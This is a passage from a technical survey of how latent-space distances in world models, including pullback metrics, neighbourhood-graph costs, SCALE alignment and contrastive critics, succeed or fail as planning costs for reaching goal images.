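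Let $A$ be an indeterminacy transformation from model $a$ to model $b$, so that $g_b(A(z)) = g_a(z)$. By the chain rule, $J_a = J_b J_A$, and therefore

$$M_a = J_a^\top J_a = J_A^\top M_b\, J_A.$$

A small step and its image under $A$ have the same length when each is measured with the pullback metric of its own latent space. $A$ therefore preserves the length of every curve, so it is an isometry between the two spaces under these metrics. This makes geodesic distances, angles, areas and volumes identifiable. The theorem applies even to the stirring map, which left a Gaussian prior unchanged but reordered the goal's neighbours. A designer can compute geodesic distances after training, without changing the loss.

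Injectivity is the hardest of the assumptions to meet. Normalizing flows, which build the decoder from invertible steps, satisfy it, but an ordinary VAE may not. If a decoder draws a joint at angle $z$ as $(\cos z, \sin z)$, the latent values 0 and $2\pi$ produce identical images, yet the shortest latent path between them has length $2\pi$. A robot could match the goal image and still receive the penalty for a full turn. A4 is also an idealisation, because two finite training runs rarely learn exactly the same surface. In practice, geodesic distances varied less between training runs than Euclidean ones, even for a VAE without guaranteed injectivity.

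Syrota and colleagues also show that Euclidean latent distance agrees with distance along the surface only if $M(z)$ is the same multiple of the identity matrix everywhere, which requires the surface to have zero curvature. A cylinder meets this requirement, because a sheet of paper can roll up without stretching, but a sphere doesn't. Hauberg compares latent spaces to maps of the Earth. A theorem that Gauss proved in 1827 implies that every flat map of any part of a sphere distorts distances. Using length along the curve as the coordinate straightens the parabola, or any other single curve, but most surfaces with two or more latent coordinates can't be straightened.

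They state the proposition more strongly, claiming that Euclidean distance can be identifiable only if the decoder is flat. That is too strong a claim about all training methods, because the proof assumes that Euclidean distance is supposed to equal the pullback distance. In the Gaussian world of Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, LeJEPA recovers Euclidean distances between the true variables however curved the surface of images is. The proposition shows that a straight-line distance, which is easy to compute, generally can't also measure change in the image.

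### Regions without data

The shortest path depends on what the decoder produces between the training images, which can make the distance misleading. Suppose the decoder fills a latent region that contains no encoded training images with blends in which one puck fades out while another fades in. A path through that region can move the puck 100 pixels with a length of 14, while sliding the puck there gives a length of 447. The geodesic would then pass through images the camera has never recorded.

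*Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (Hauberg, 2018) shows that common fitting methods produce shortest paths that leave the data. Hauberg placed data on a circle in a two-dimensional latent space, embedded the circle in 1,000 dimensions, and fitted a decoder by kernel regression, a method that predicts from nearby examples. The shortest paths should have been arcs of the circle. With one standard kernel, the output levelled off to zero away from the data, so the metric was zero there and paths crossed these regions, which Hauberg calls "teleports", without adding any length. With another kernel, the decoder extrapolated linearly and the paths were almost straight lines. Denser data on the circle wouldn't help, because the problem arises where there is no data.

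Paths stay on the surface only if the metric is large away from the data. According to Hauberg, it is enough for the metric's smallest eigenvalue to reach $r^2$ far from the data, where $r$ is the largest distance between two points on the surface. Ordinary regularisation makes the metric smaller instead, because it favours smooth decoders with small derivatives.

A decoder that also estimates its own uncertainty can supply the missing cost. Many VAE decoders output a mean $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ for each pixel, which describes a random surface

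$$x(z) = \mu(z) + \sigma(z)\odot\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, compute the average pullback metric of this surface. Its Jacobian is $J_\mu + \operatorname{diag}(\epsilon) J_\sigma$. Since the noise has mean zero and variance one, the cross terms vanish on average and

$$\mathbb{E}[M(z)] = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma.$$

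The second term lengthens paths that run into uncertain regions. It depends on the slope of $\sigma$, so it adds length where a path enters or leaves such a region, but none where $\sigma$ is constant, even if $\sigma$ is high there. If a designer fixes $\sigma$ at one everywhere, the term disappears. Arvanitidis and colleagues found that many public VAE implementations do this.

A learned $\sigma$ isn't reliable either, because training fits it only where there are data. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore model the precision $1/\sigma^2$ as a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on clusters of encoded training images. The precision falls nearly to zero away from the bumps, so $\sigma$ becomes large there. They tested the resulting distances by sorting images of handwritten digits into three clusters. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, the F-measure (a score for how well the clusters match the true digits)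 rose from 77.6% with Euclidean distance to 94.3% with the new distances. For 5, 6 and 9, it rose from 64.9% to 81.1%.

This remedy partly brings back the original problem. The theorem of Syrota and colleagues compares two versions of the same finished decoder, but the bumps have centres and widths in latent coordinates. A designer who fits them after a reparametrization therefore gets a different $\sigma$ between the clusters and possibly different shortest paths. Syrota and colleagues avoid the bumps by training eight decoders and measuring each step of a path between the outputs of two randomly chosen ones, so disagreement makes the path longer. *Curveball Steering* (2026) instead averages the pullback metrics of several decoders and adds a small multiple of the identity matrix. This term adds a small amount of ordinary latent length, which isn't invariant.

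### Expected length and Fisher–Rao distance

The average metric gives a random step a greater length than its expected length. Suppose a step on the random surface has length 1 or 3 with equal probability. Its expected length is 2, but the average metric gives $\sqrt{(1+9)/2} \approx 2.24$. The squared values differ by 1, which is the variance of the length, so for a given expected length, the average metric makes a step longer the more its length varies. *Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry* (2022) credits this observation to Eklund and Hauberg (2019) and studies the distance based on expected length. For images the difference should be small, because the variance of the metric vanishes as the number of pixels grows, a result that *Latent Space Oddity* takes from earlier work.

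Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling back information geometry*, change what the path passes through. They treat the decoder's output as a probability distribution over images and measure each small step by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x|z)\,\Vert\,p(x|z+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top M(z)\,\delta.$$

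The matrix $M(z)$ is now the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures how easily one could use samples to tell the two distributions apart. The method works for any decoder with a differentiable KL divergence, including decoders for text or other discrete data. To find a shortest path, one minimises the sum of the divergences between successive points.

The choice of noise distribution determines how much a change in each pixel counts toward length. If each pixel $i$ has Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation $s_i$, the divergence is $\sum_i (\Delta\mu_i)^2/(2s_i^2)$, so the same change in mean counts ten times as much toward length in a pixel with a tenth of the standard deviation. If the decoder instead gives each pixel a probability of being white, raising that probability from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Arvanitidis and colleagues acknowledge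 that the Fisher–Rao geometry is a modelling decision that doesn't change with the data.

### Pixels as the unit of distance

All these distances are unchanged by reparametrization because they are computed from the decoder's outputs. This holds for any way of comparing outputs, including a bad one. With ordinary pixel distance, changing the brightness of 1,000 pixels gives a length $\sqrt{1000/10} = 10$ times that of changing 10 pixels by the same amount. A shadow falling across the table can therefore add more length than the press of a button.

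Syrota and colleagues raise this objection, asking whether they have only replaced one difficult problem with another. They answer that most data come with units of measurement, which makes it easier to pick a suitable observation metric, and that choosing it explicitly makes the analysis more transparent. They also stress that they apply this metric only to infinitesimal steps along the surface, never directly between distant images.

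For some data, distances along the data surface have meaningful units. *Metrics for Probabilistic Geometries* (2014), an early paper on random pullback metrics, evaluates latent paths through human poses by tracking the length of the subject's forearm in centimetres. A centimetre means the same thing for an arm and a leg. Pixels also have a common unit, brightness, but the designer can't use it to determine how much a block's position matters compared with an arm's.

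Suppose a block has the same dimensions as the 10-pixel puck, and the arm is a bar 90 pixels tall with the same contrast. Each pixel of sideways travel adds 4.5 to the distance for the block and $\sqrt{180} \approx 13.4$ for the arm. If one plan leaves the arm 5 pixels off and another leaves the block 10 pixels off, their distances to the goal are 67 and 45, so the planner chooses the plan that misplaces the block. Repainting the block to a tenth of its original contrast with the table would make each pixel of arm error count as much as 30 pixels of block error. Brightening every pixel of a 224-by-224 image by 0.02 also adds 4.5, the same as moving the original block one pixel.

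Measuring in infinitesimal steps makes the distance grow as an object moves farther away, which direct pixel error does not do. It doesn't correct these weights, because every small step already weights the arm three times as heavily as the block. The argument from transparency is stronger, because the designer can see that the unit is brightness and can change it, for example by giving more weight to the pixels around the block. But the designer must then decide which pixels matter, and the goal image alone doesn't determine that.

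### Uses in reinforcement learning and robotics

Some applications avoid the problem by decoding into physical quantities instead of pixels. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a pullback distance to keep an agent near familiar situations. In offline RL, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more, so its model of the environment may be badly wrong far from them. Tennenholtz and Mannor encode the current state and action together, decode the next state, and lower the reward by a penalty based on the geodesic distance to the five nearest recorded examples.

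They illustrated the distance in a grid of four rooms, where the observation is the agent's position. They trained the model on 10,000 random moves and compared distances from one marked square. The farthest squares by geodesic distance were in the room behind at least two doorways, which matches the walking distance. Latent Euclidean distance didn't separate the other rooms properly, and straight-line distance between positions is unaffected by the walls. Since the decoder outputs positions, the detour around the walls presumably comes from the uncertainty term, which makes paths through places with no data longer.

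The geodesic penalty gave a higher return than a Euclidean one on eight of nine data sets of simulated walking and running robots. The gap was widest for a running robot with recordings of random movements (2,560 against 512). A standard method that uses an ensemble's disagreement did better than the geodesic penalty on some data sets, including that one (4,114). In simulated driving, the geodesic penalty clearly outperformed both alternatives. The geodesic penalty took about five times as long to compute as a penalty based on the decoder's variance. Tennenholtz and Mannor suggest decoding other quantities, such as rewards or the estimated values of actions. A distance built that way would measure change in the task, but the designer would already need to have a reward.

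In robotics, *Learning Riemannian Manifolds for Geodesic Motion Skills* (2021) uses the shortest path as the robot's movement. A VAE learns from demonstrated motions, and its uncertainty term keeps the path close to them. To avoid an obstacle, the method rescales the metric while the robot is operating, which makes paths near the obstacle longer. *Reactive Motion Generation on Learned Riemannian Manifolds* (2022), a follow-up, notes that geodesics are often straight lines when the model ignores uncertainty in the data.

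None of these systems rewards an agent for approaching a goal photograph. *PAMD* (2026), from visual RL, comes closer. Its latent distance gives each direction a weight that varies with position. *PAMD* learns these weights as part of the representation and doesn't compute geodesics.

### A neighbourhood graph for LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel has no decoder, so it has no pullback metric of this kind. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* also measures distances along the data surface, but estimates that surface from the latent vectors.

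The paper examines the TwoRoom task, in which a point moves from one room to another through a doorway. For every permitted position on a grid, the researchers rendered the image, encoded it and computed LeWorldModel's usual squared Euclidean cost. They compared this cost with the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal. For one goal they studied in detail, the rank correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole map. (A value of 1 means the two orders agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The cost was low around the goal but also in some places far from it. In three failed trials, the agent stopped in such places, 83 to 109 pixels from the goal by the shortest path.

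The latent vectors still encoded the agent's position. Methods that draw a two-dimensional map from each vector's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the rooms, while methods that use the straight-line distances between all pairs of vectors folded the layout onto itself. The researchers conclude that the latent vectors lie near a curved surface that bends back toward itself, so two distant positions can have latent vectors that are close in a straight line.

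Their Neighborhood Graph Cost works as follows:

1. Before planning, encode 5,000 training images, each from a different episode.
2. Join two encodings by an edge if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours in Euclidean distance. Give the edge that distance as its length.
3. If the graph falls into separate pieces, join them by the shortest available links. Then compute the shortest path between every two nodes.
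4. During planning, connect the goal's encoding and each predicted encoding to their four nearest nodes, and use the shortest total path as the cost.
5. If the prediction and the goal lie within each other's immediate neighbourhood, use their direct Euclidean distance instead.

The encoder, predictor and search method stay the same. The paths between nodes are computed in advance, so scoring 300 candidates takes less than a millisecond and does not require a new geodesic optimisation for each one.

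The table gives success rates at the farthest goals tested, 75 steps ahead in TwoRoom and 100 in the other tasks. The control in the third column keeps the graph's nodes but uses straight-line distances between them. The last column gives the rank correlation between the graph cost and a measure of physical distance.

| Task | Euclidean cost | Same nodes, straight lines | Graph cost | Graph cost vs physical distance |
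|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 27.3% | 41.3% | 94.6% | 0.94 |
| Reacher | 80.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.99 |
| Cube | 34.8% | 33.0% | 50.6% | 0.75 |
| Push-T | 12.8% | 9.8% | 27.9% | 0.55 |

The control shows that most of the gain comes from the paths along the graph, not from keeping predictions near the training data. Other tests also suggest that the Euclidean cost limits success. When the researchers replaced the predictor with the simulator itself, the Euclidean cost succeeded at 19% of the farthest TwoRoom goals, while the graph cost succeeded at all of them. Giving the Euclidean planner four times as many candidates raised its success by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task. Each plan covers only 25 steps, too few to reach the farthest goals, so the planner has to choose among intermediate positions, which the Euclidean cost ranks badly.

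The gains are smaller in tasks that involve objects. Even with exact predictions, planning with the graph cost reached only 74% of the farthest Cube goals and 36% of those in Push-T. The researchers point to contact as a reason, since a gripper touching a cube and one a few millimetres away look almost the same, but only the first can lift it. Weighting is another difficulty. For Cube, the researchers measure physical distance as the gap between gripper and cube plus the gap between cube and goal. They chose to weight the two gaps equally, and the graph is not built to match that weighting.

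### Why the graph is not invariant

The graph cost uses latent Euclidean distance to choose neighbours, set the length of each edge and score predictions close to the goal, so it depends on the arbitrary choice of latent coordinates. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that which of two goals is closer can differ between two equally exact latent models, provided that the directions from the current state to the goals are linearly independent. The proof applies a linear change of coordinates, which also alters the graph's edge lengths.

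Suppose the stored encodings form a square grid with one coordinate for the block and one for the arm, and each edge has length 1. An outcome two edges from the goal in the block direction is at distance 2, and one three edges away in the arm direction is at distance 3. If a reparametrization doubles the block coordinate, the distances become 4 and 3, so the planner switches to the second outcome even if the edges still join the same nodes. A pullback metric would have halved the length of a unit step in the stretched direction and kept the original order.

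LeWorldModel's SIGReg term discourages this stretch but permits nonlinear distortions such as stirring. In practice, the results were fairly stable across two further training runs, with the graph's advantage over the Euclidean cost staying within 4 percentage points of the original in all but one setting. The exception was TwoRoom at the farthest goals, where one graph contained two edges that passed through the wall. On that graph, the planner solved 16% of the problems whose shortest path used those edges and 96% of the rest.

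Such false links depend on how densely the images cover the latent space. With 2,500 nodes instead of 5,000, one edge crossed the wall, and success at the farthest goals fell from 95.7% to 73.3% on the problems tested. With 60 neighbours per node instead of 15, success fell to 45.0%. A reparametrization that brought the two sides of the wall closer could create the same kind of link without changing the data.

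Using pixel differences to choose neighbours and set edge lengths would make the graph independent of the latent coordinates, but distances would again depend on how the pixels are weighted. Edge lengths could instead be the number of time steps between images, so that distance measures travel time. Near the goal, though, the present method returns the Euclidean distance, so the encoder's original trade-off between the block and the arm still applies when a robot can get close to the goal image but can't match it exactly.

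## What straight-line latent distance tracks in trained encoders

An encoder can record a block's position to the millimetre and still place images with very different block positions close together in latent space. The position is decodable, meaning that another model can recover it from the encoding. But the latent space lacks distance alignment, which requires observations that differ more in the task state to lie farther apart. A planner that minimises Euclidean distance needs alignment, but researchers more often test decodability.

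The usual test is a probe, a small model that learns to predict a variable, such as the block's position, from the frozen encoder's output. A linear probe can't detect a linear stretch of latent space. If a matrix $W$ recovers the block's position from $z$, then $WA^{-1}$ recovers it equally well from $Az$, for any invertible $A$. But the same stretch can change which of two outcomes is closer to the goal in latent space.

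### Metric leverage

Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, measure how much each latent direction contributes to distance. They use the principal directions, which are perpendicular axes along which the latent coordinates are uncorrelated over the data. Let $c_j$ be the coordinate along direction $j$, with its mean subtracted, and let $\lambda_j$ be its variance. The squared distance between two encodings is the sum of $(c_j - c_j')^2$ over all directions. For two independent random observations, the difference between the coordinates has mean zero and their variances add, so

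$$\mathbb{E}[(c_j - c_j')^2] = \lambda_j + \lambda_j = 2\lambda_j.$$

This expected contribution is the direction's metric leverage. Stretching a direction threefold multiplies its leverage by nine but doesn't change its decodability. SIGReg whitens the encodings, so every direction has about the same leverage, whatever it encodes.

Equal leverage can leave the task with very little influence. Suppose an encoding has 192 independent Gaussian coordinates with variance one, and two of them are the task state. A probe can recover the task state perfectly by copying those two. The expected squared distance between two encodings is 384, of which the task coordinates contribute 4. Their contribution has a standard deviation of 4 from pair to pair, and the contribution of the other 190 coordinates has one of about 39. The correlation between squared latent distance and squared task distance is therefore

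$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{4^2 + 1520}} \approx 0.10.$$

Hu and colleagues prove a general version. With $d_z$ latent coordinates, of which $d_q$ encode the task with standard deviation $\alpha$ while the rest have standard deviation one, the correlation is

$$\rho = \left(1 + \frac{d_z - d_q}{\alpha^4 d_q}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

Halving the two task coordinates lowers the correlation from 0.10 to 0.03, while multiplying them by 4.5 raises it to 0.90. A decoder can undo the halving by doubling the coordinates.

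The calculation assumes that the other 190 coordinates are independent of the task. In a simulator where little moves except the agent, most of these coordinates must be functions of the agent's position, so they also tend to differ more between positions that are farther apart. Real encoders can therefore do better than 0.10.

### Measurements on five tasks

Hu and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of DINOv2, a large image encoder pretrained on photographs and kept frozen. In the fifth task, PointMaze, the agent moves a ball through a maze. For each task, Hu and colleagues chose the relevant state variables, scaled each to unit variance, and computed the rank correlation between squared latent distance and squared state distance over pairs of unseen images. They measured decodability as the average $R^2$ of linear probes for the same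 variables.

| Task | Decodability, LeWorldModel | Decodability, DINO-WM | Alignment, LeWorldModel | Alignment, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.92 | 0.87 | .13 | .70 |
| Reacher | 0.999 | 0.990 | .18 | .46 |
| Cube | 0.81 | 0.85 | .00 | .46 |
| Two-Room | 0.995 | 0.997 | .41 | .85 |
| PointMaze | 0.999 | 0.998 | .52 | .50 |

In Cube, probes recover each coordinate of the block's position from LeWorldModel with an $R^2$ of about 0.99 and largely fail only on the gripper's rotation, which lowers the average $R^2$. Yet latent distance has no correlation with distance in the task state. In Push-T, the state is slightly easier to decode from LeWorldModel than from DINO-WM, but DINO-WM's latent distances track distance in the task state far better.

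The decodability comparison is less secure than the alignment comparison. Maes and colleagues also probed the block's angle in Push-T and found it easier to decode from DINO-WM, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues trained LeWorldModel separately for *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) and got similar alignments on Push-T (.14), Two-Room (.41) and Cube (.02), but a much lower alignment on Reacher (.01).

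Planning can succeed despite poor alignment. With the largest search budget, LeWorldModel solved 92% of Hu and colleagues' Push-T problems, although its alignment was .13. This is likely because alignment is a correlation over random pairs of images, most of them far apart, while the goals in these tests were only 25 steps ahead. Latent distance can rank nearby outcomes well and distant ones badly, as it does for LeWorldModel in Two-Room.

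### Training the distances to match the task state

Hu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, adds a term to LeWorldModel's loss that rewards alignment. At each training step it samples 4,096 pairs of images, half from the same short clip and half from different episodes. For pair $k$, let $x_k$ be the squared latent distance and $y_k$ the squared distance between the standardised task states. The added term is

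$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(x, y),$$

with weight 0.1. The simulator supplies the task states during training, but the planner still uses only images and the ordinary Euclidean cost.

In a control called Aux, a small network learns to predict the same state variables from the encoding, and its error also trains the encoder. This rewards decodability rather than alignment, because the network can amplify a coordinate that has almost no effect on latent distance.

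The table gives alignment and planning success. The success rates are for planning with iCEM, a more efficient variant of the cross-entropy method, and are averaged over five search budgets ranging from 30 to 9,000 candidate plans.

| Task | Alignment, SCALE | Alignment, Aux | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, SCALE | Success, Aux | Success, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | .77 | .18 | 63.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 51.7% |
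| Reacher | .53 | .17 | 78.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Cube | .56 | .03 | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Two-Room | .77 | .41 | 82.5% | 92.7% | 83.3% | 98.2% |
| PointMaze | .80 | .52 | 80.9% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 90.4% |

SCALE also beat LeWorldModel on all five tasks with the standard cross-entropy method, by 0.3 to 11.7 percentage points. Aux beat LeWorldModel in seven of the ten comparisons, tied once, and did worse on PointMaze with both search methods.

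Two-Room gives the clearest evidence that geometry itself matters. The agent's position was already almost perfectly decodable from LeWorldModel, so Aux had little to add and gained less than one point, while SCALE gained ten. The evidence from manipulation is weaker. In Cube, Aux achieved almost two thirds of SCALE's gain with hardly any alignment, and in Push-T it slightly outperformed SCALE. Similarly, an auxiliary network that Zhu and colleagues trained to predict where objects are in the image raised success on Push-T from 91.2% to 95.2% and on Cube from 66.4% to 70.0%, while alignment stayed at .14 on Push-T and near zero on Cube.

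Increasing the weight on alignment can also lower success. In a single training run on PointMaze, the success rate was 91.7% at a weight of 0.03, 83.4% at the standard weight of 0.1, and 75.2% at a weight of 1, below the 80.2% without SCALE.

The designer also has to choose the task state, which determines how much each object contributes to the task distance. For Cube, Hu and colleagues use nine standardised numbers, six for the gripper and three for the block. The gripper therefore accounts for two thirds of the expected squared task distance, although only the block's position counts for success. Even an encoder perfectly aligned with this target could place an outcome that matches the gripper but misplaces the block closer to the goal than one that places the block correctly but doesn't match the gripper.

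### Errors in the predicted encodings

DINO-WM's distances follow the Push-T state far better than LeWorldModel's, but DINO-WM solves fewer Push-T problems. The planner compares predicted encodings, and prediction errors can reverse the order of two candidates. If one outcome lies at distance 1 from the goal and another at 1.3, an error of 0.2 away from the goal for the first and 0.2 toward it for the second gives predicted distances of 1.2 and 1.1.

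To measure these errors, Hu and colleagues ran candidate plans in the simulator, encoded the final images and compared them with the predictions. They divided the squared error by the average squared distance between random pairs of final encodings to make models with different latent scales comparable. In Push-T, this rollout error was 0.035 for LeWorldModel and 0.282 for DINO-WM. In unsquared distance, LeWorldModel's predictions are off by about a fifth of the typical distance between two final encodings, and DINO-WM's by about half.

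On all five tasks, the model with the lower rollout error had the higher iCEM success rate. LeWorldModel did better on both measures in Push-T and Reacher, DINO-WM did better in Two-Room and PointMaze, and the two were nearly level in Cube. This is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers only five tasks and two models that differ in many ways. A probe also recovers the block's angle, which has to be right for success in Push-T, less accurately from DINO-WM's encoding than from LeWorldModel's ($R^2$ of 0.59 against 0.87 for the angle's sine).

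DINO-WM's predictions order about 85% of pairs of Push-T candidates the same way the real encodings do, close to LeWorldModel's 87%. This measure can understate the importance of rollout error. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that it covers all candidates, whereas the cross-entropy method keeps only the best-scoring ones. Errors among the best few can ruin a plan without changing the overall agreement much.

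Hu and colleagues also prove a bound that separates the two causes of failure. Among $M$ candidates, let $\rho$ be the correlation between squared latent distance and squared task distance to the goal, computed from real outcomes, and let $s_z$ and $s_q$ be the standard deviations of those two quantities. Let $C_z$ be the largest latent distance to the goal and $C_{\text{roll}}$ the largest prediction error. The chosen plan's squared task distance then exceeds the best candidate's by at most

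$$2 s_q\sqrt{M(1-\rho)} + \frac{2 s_q}{s_z}\big(2 C_z C_{\text{roll}} + C_{\text{roll}}^2\big).$$

The first term comes from misalignment and the second from prediction error. With perfect alignment and perfect predictions, both terms are zero and the planner picks the best candidate. At realistic values, the bound is too loose to forecast anything. With 300 candidates and $\rho = 0.77$, the first term alone allows an excess of about 17 standard deviations.

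SCALE also lowered rollout error on every task, by 21% in Push-T and Two-Room but by less than 1% in Cube. Some of its planning gains may therefore come from better predictions.

### Discarding the least predictable directions

Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, improve the distance without state labels. They argue that SIGReg gives full variance to directions that carry no useful signal, which then add noise to the planning cost. Whitening has made all the variances about equal, so they can't find these directions by variance and instead look for directions that are hard to predict.

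They keep LeWorldModel frozen and fit a matrix $A$ such that $Az$ predicts the next encoding. If the encodings are standard Gaussian at every step, the part of the next encoding that $Az$ doesn't explain must have covariance $I - AA^\top$. A direction that keeps 99% of its value from one step to the next has an unexplained variance of $1 - 0.99^2 \approx 0.02$, and one that keeps 30% has 0.91. The planner computes Euclidean distance using only the $k$ directions with the least unexplained variance. They choose $k$ using trial runs, and they restrict $A$ so that the same directions remain the most predictable over any number of steps.

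With goals 50 steps ahead, this raised success from 60.0% to 96.7% in Two-Room and from 42.0% to 96.7% in a U-shaped PointMaze. Random sets of $k$ directions gave no comparable gain. The result fits Maes and colleagues' suggestion that LeWorldModel does poorly in Two-Room because SIGReg spreads a very simple world over 192 dimensions. It also fits the Gaussian theory in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, where nonlinear functions of the state lose correlation over time faster than the state itself, so discarding unpredictable directions would remove mostly nonlinear functions.

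The gains on Push-T, Reacher and Cube were marginal. In Cube, the two most predictable directions recover the block's horizontal position with an $R^2$ above 0.9, but even the 32 most predictable contain no linear information about the block's height or the gripper's opening. A planner restricted to those 32 directions would have trouble telling a lifted block from one on the table. Predictability also depends on the policy that collected the data, because Jang and Ryoo fit $A$ to that policy's motion without including actions.

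### Reconstruction and pixel salience

The training loss affects how strongly each variable influences latent distance. Reconstruction losses measure pixel error, which Nair and colleagues had rejected as a reward. In *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019) recorded pixel distance while an agent steered a ball around a wall to a position shown in a goal image. During the four-second trip, pixel distance stayed at the same noisy level until the ball was close to the goal. It never fell to zero afterwards because no later image matched the goal image exactly. They trained an encoder on travel time instead.

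Pixel error determines what is worth encoding for an autoencoder, even though the autoencoder doesn't use pixel distance as its reward. Leaving out an object that covers $n$ pixels and differs from the background by a brightness $c$ adds about $nc^2$ to the squared error. Leaving out a 10 by 10 pixel block with full contrast adds 100, and leaving out a 3 by 3 pixel button with half contrast adds 2.25.

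Encoding an object's position lowers a VAE's loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than it adds to the KL penalty. Suppose each object is equally likely to be in any of eight separate places. Encoding which one takes at least $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ nats, which adds at least 10.4 to the loss at $\beta = 5$, the value Nair and colleagues used. Without this information, the decoder's best output is a faint copy of the object in all eight places. With unit pixel variance, encoding the position improves the reconstruction term by about 44 for the block and 1 for the button, so the VAE lowers its loss by encoding the block's position but raises it by encoding the button's.

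Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested the related claim that reconstruction favours whatever varies most in pixels. The claim holds exactly for a linear autoencoder, whose best solution keeps the principal directions of the images, and they found that deep autoencoders learn those directions first too. A classifier trained on photographs filtered to keep only the directions that explain 90% of pixel variance reached 45% accuracy on TinyImagenet, while one trained on low-variance directions that explain 20% reached 55%. They also found networks with equal reconstruction error whose encodings supported anywhere from about 50% to almost 90% accuracy on another set of photographs, so the loss didn't determine how useful the encodings were.

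These experiments concern pixel variance, which depends on an object's contrast and movement as well as its size, and they test classification, not control. Encoders don't always lose small objects. Sobal and colleagues trained encoders on videos of a single moving dot over distracting backgrounds in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022). With tuned settings, the encoders trained by reconstruction preserved the dot's position well until the noise was more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

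### Prediction and predictable features

Filling the latent vector with easily predicted features lowers the prediction loss. If each latent coordinate has variance one, a coordinate adds 0.01 to the loss when 99% of the variance in its next value is predictable, and 0.4 when 60% is predictable. The number of pixels a feature covers does not directly affect the loss.

Features that never change are the easiest to predict. Sobal and colleagues point out that when each video has its own fixed background noise, an encoder can copy some of that noise. The next encoding then equals the present one, so the prediction error is zero. Because the noise differs between videos, the encoding also satisfies the loss terms that prevent collapse. The loss therefore reaches its minimum even though the encoding contains nothing about the dot. In their experiments, JEPAs failed to capture the dot over fixed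 backgrounds, despite tuning, but captured it easily when the background changed at every frame. Reconstruction worked with both kinds of background.

LeWorldModel has the same tendency. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, trained it on a version of Pong with a fast ball, two bats and a slowly changing score. Probes recovered the score almost perfectly but did no better than guessing the average for the ball and the bats. Apart from velocities, six numbers describe each image, so 192 latent dimensions should have been plenty. Karmann and colleagues regard the failure as a fundamental limitation, not a matter of settings. Their Pong results only partly support that, because a search over settings cut the error for the ball from 100% of its variance to 16%, and for the bats to 2%. In a golf game with moving obstacles, tuning barely helped.

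Predictability on its own doesn't decide whether a feature survives. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, prove that an ideally trained JEPA selects a set $S$ of features, among those that fit the latent distribution, whose joint present values $Y_t(S)$ carry the most information about their own next values:

$$\max_S\; I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big).$$

Suppose a traffic light changes at random between red and green, and a cyclist rides or stops according to the light one step earlier. Each scores zero alone because neither predicts its own next state, but together they score one bit because the present light determines what the cyclist does next. An encoder that keeps the cyclist therefore scores higher if it also keeps the unpredictable light. In controlled image sequences, Levy and colleagues found that an unpredictable feature became easier to decode as it became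 more useful for predicting other features.

Their theory also suggests that a predictor which receives the agent's actions will favour what the agent can influence. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in a test where one ball bounced around by itself and the agent had to move another to a target. LeWorldModel's latent distance correlated at .40 with differences in the bouncing ball's position and at .00 with differences in the controlled ball's position. Planning succeeded in about 1% of trials, compared with 92% after Zhu and colleagues trained the encoder to reveal both positions. They conclude that the original encoder had failed to represent the controlled ball. The correlation alone can't establish that, since LeWorldModel's alignment is also zero in Cube, where the block is almost perfectly decodable. The encoder may have omitted the ball, or recorded its position in directions that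 contribute too little to latent distance to affect the plan.

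## What contrastive inner products estimate

A contrastive loss trains the inner product of two encodings, which has an exact meaning when each true pair consists of moments from the same recording. At the optimum, it is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of reaching a goal after a given action, divided by how common the goal is in the data overall. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, derived this result and let the inner product take the place of a latent-distance reward. (Contrastive methods that pair two altered copies of one image estimate a different ratio.)

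### A classifier for future states

The method trains two encoders. One maps the current state and an action to a vector $\phi(s,a)$, and the other maps a possible future state $g$ to a vector $\psi(g)$. Their inner product,

$$f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g),$$

is a contrastive critic, a score that training adjusts to tell true pairs from random ones.

For a recorded state and action, the true partner is a state from later in the same trajectory. The method picks the delay $t$ at random, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so the partner follows the distribution

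$$p_\gamma(g \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = g \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a).$$

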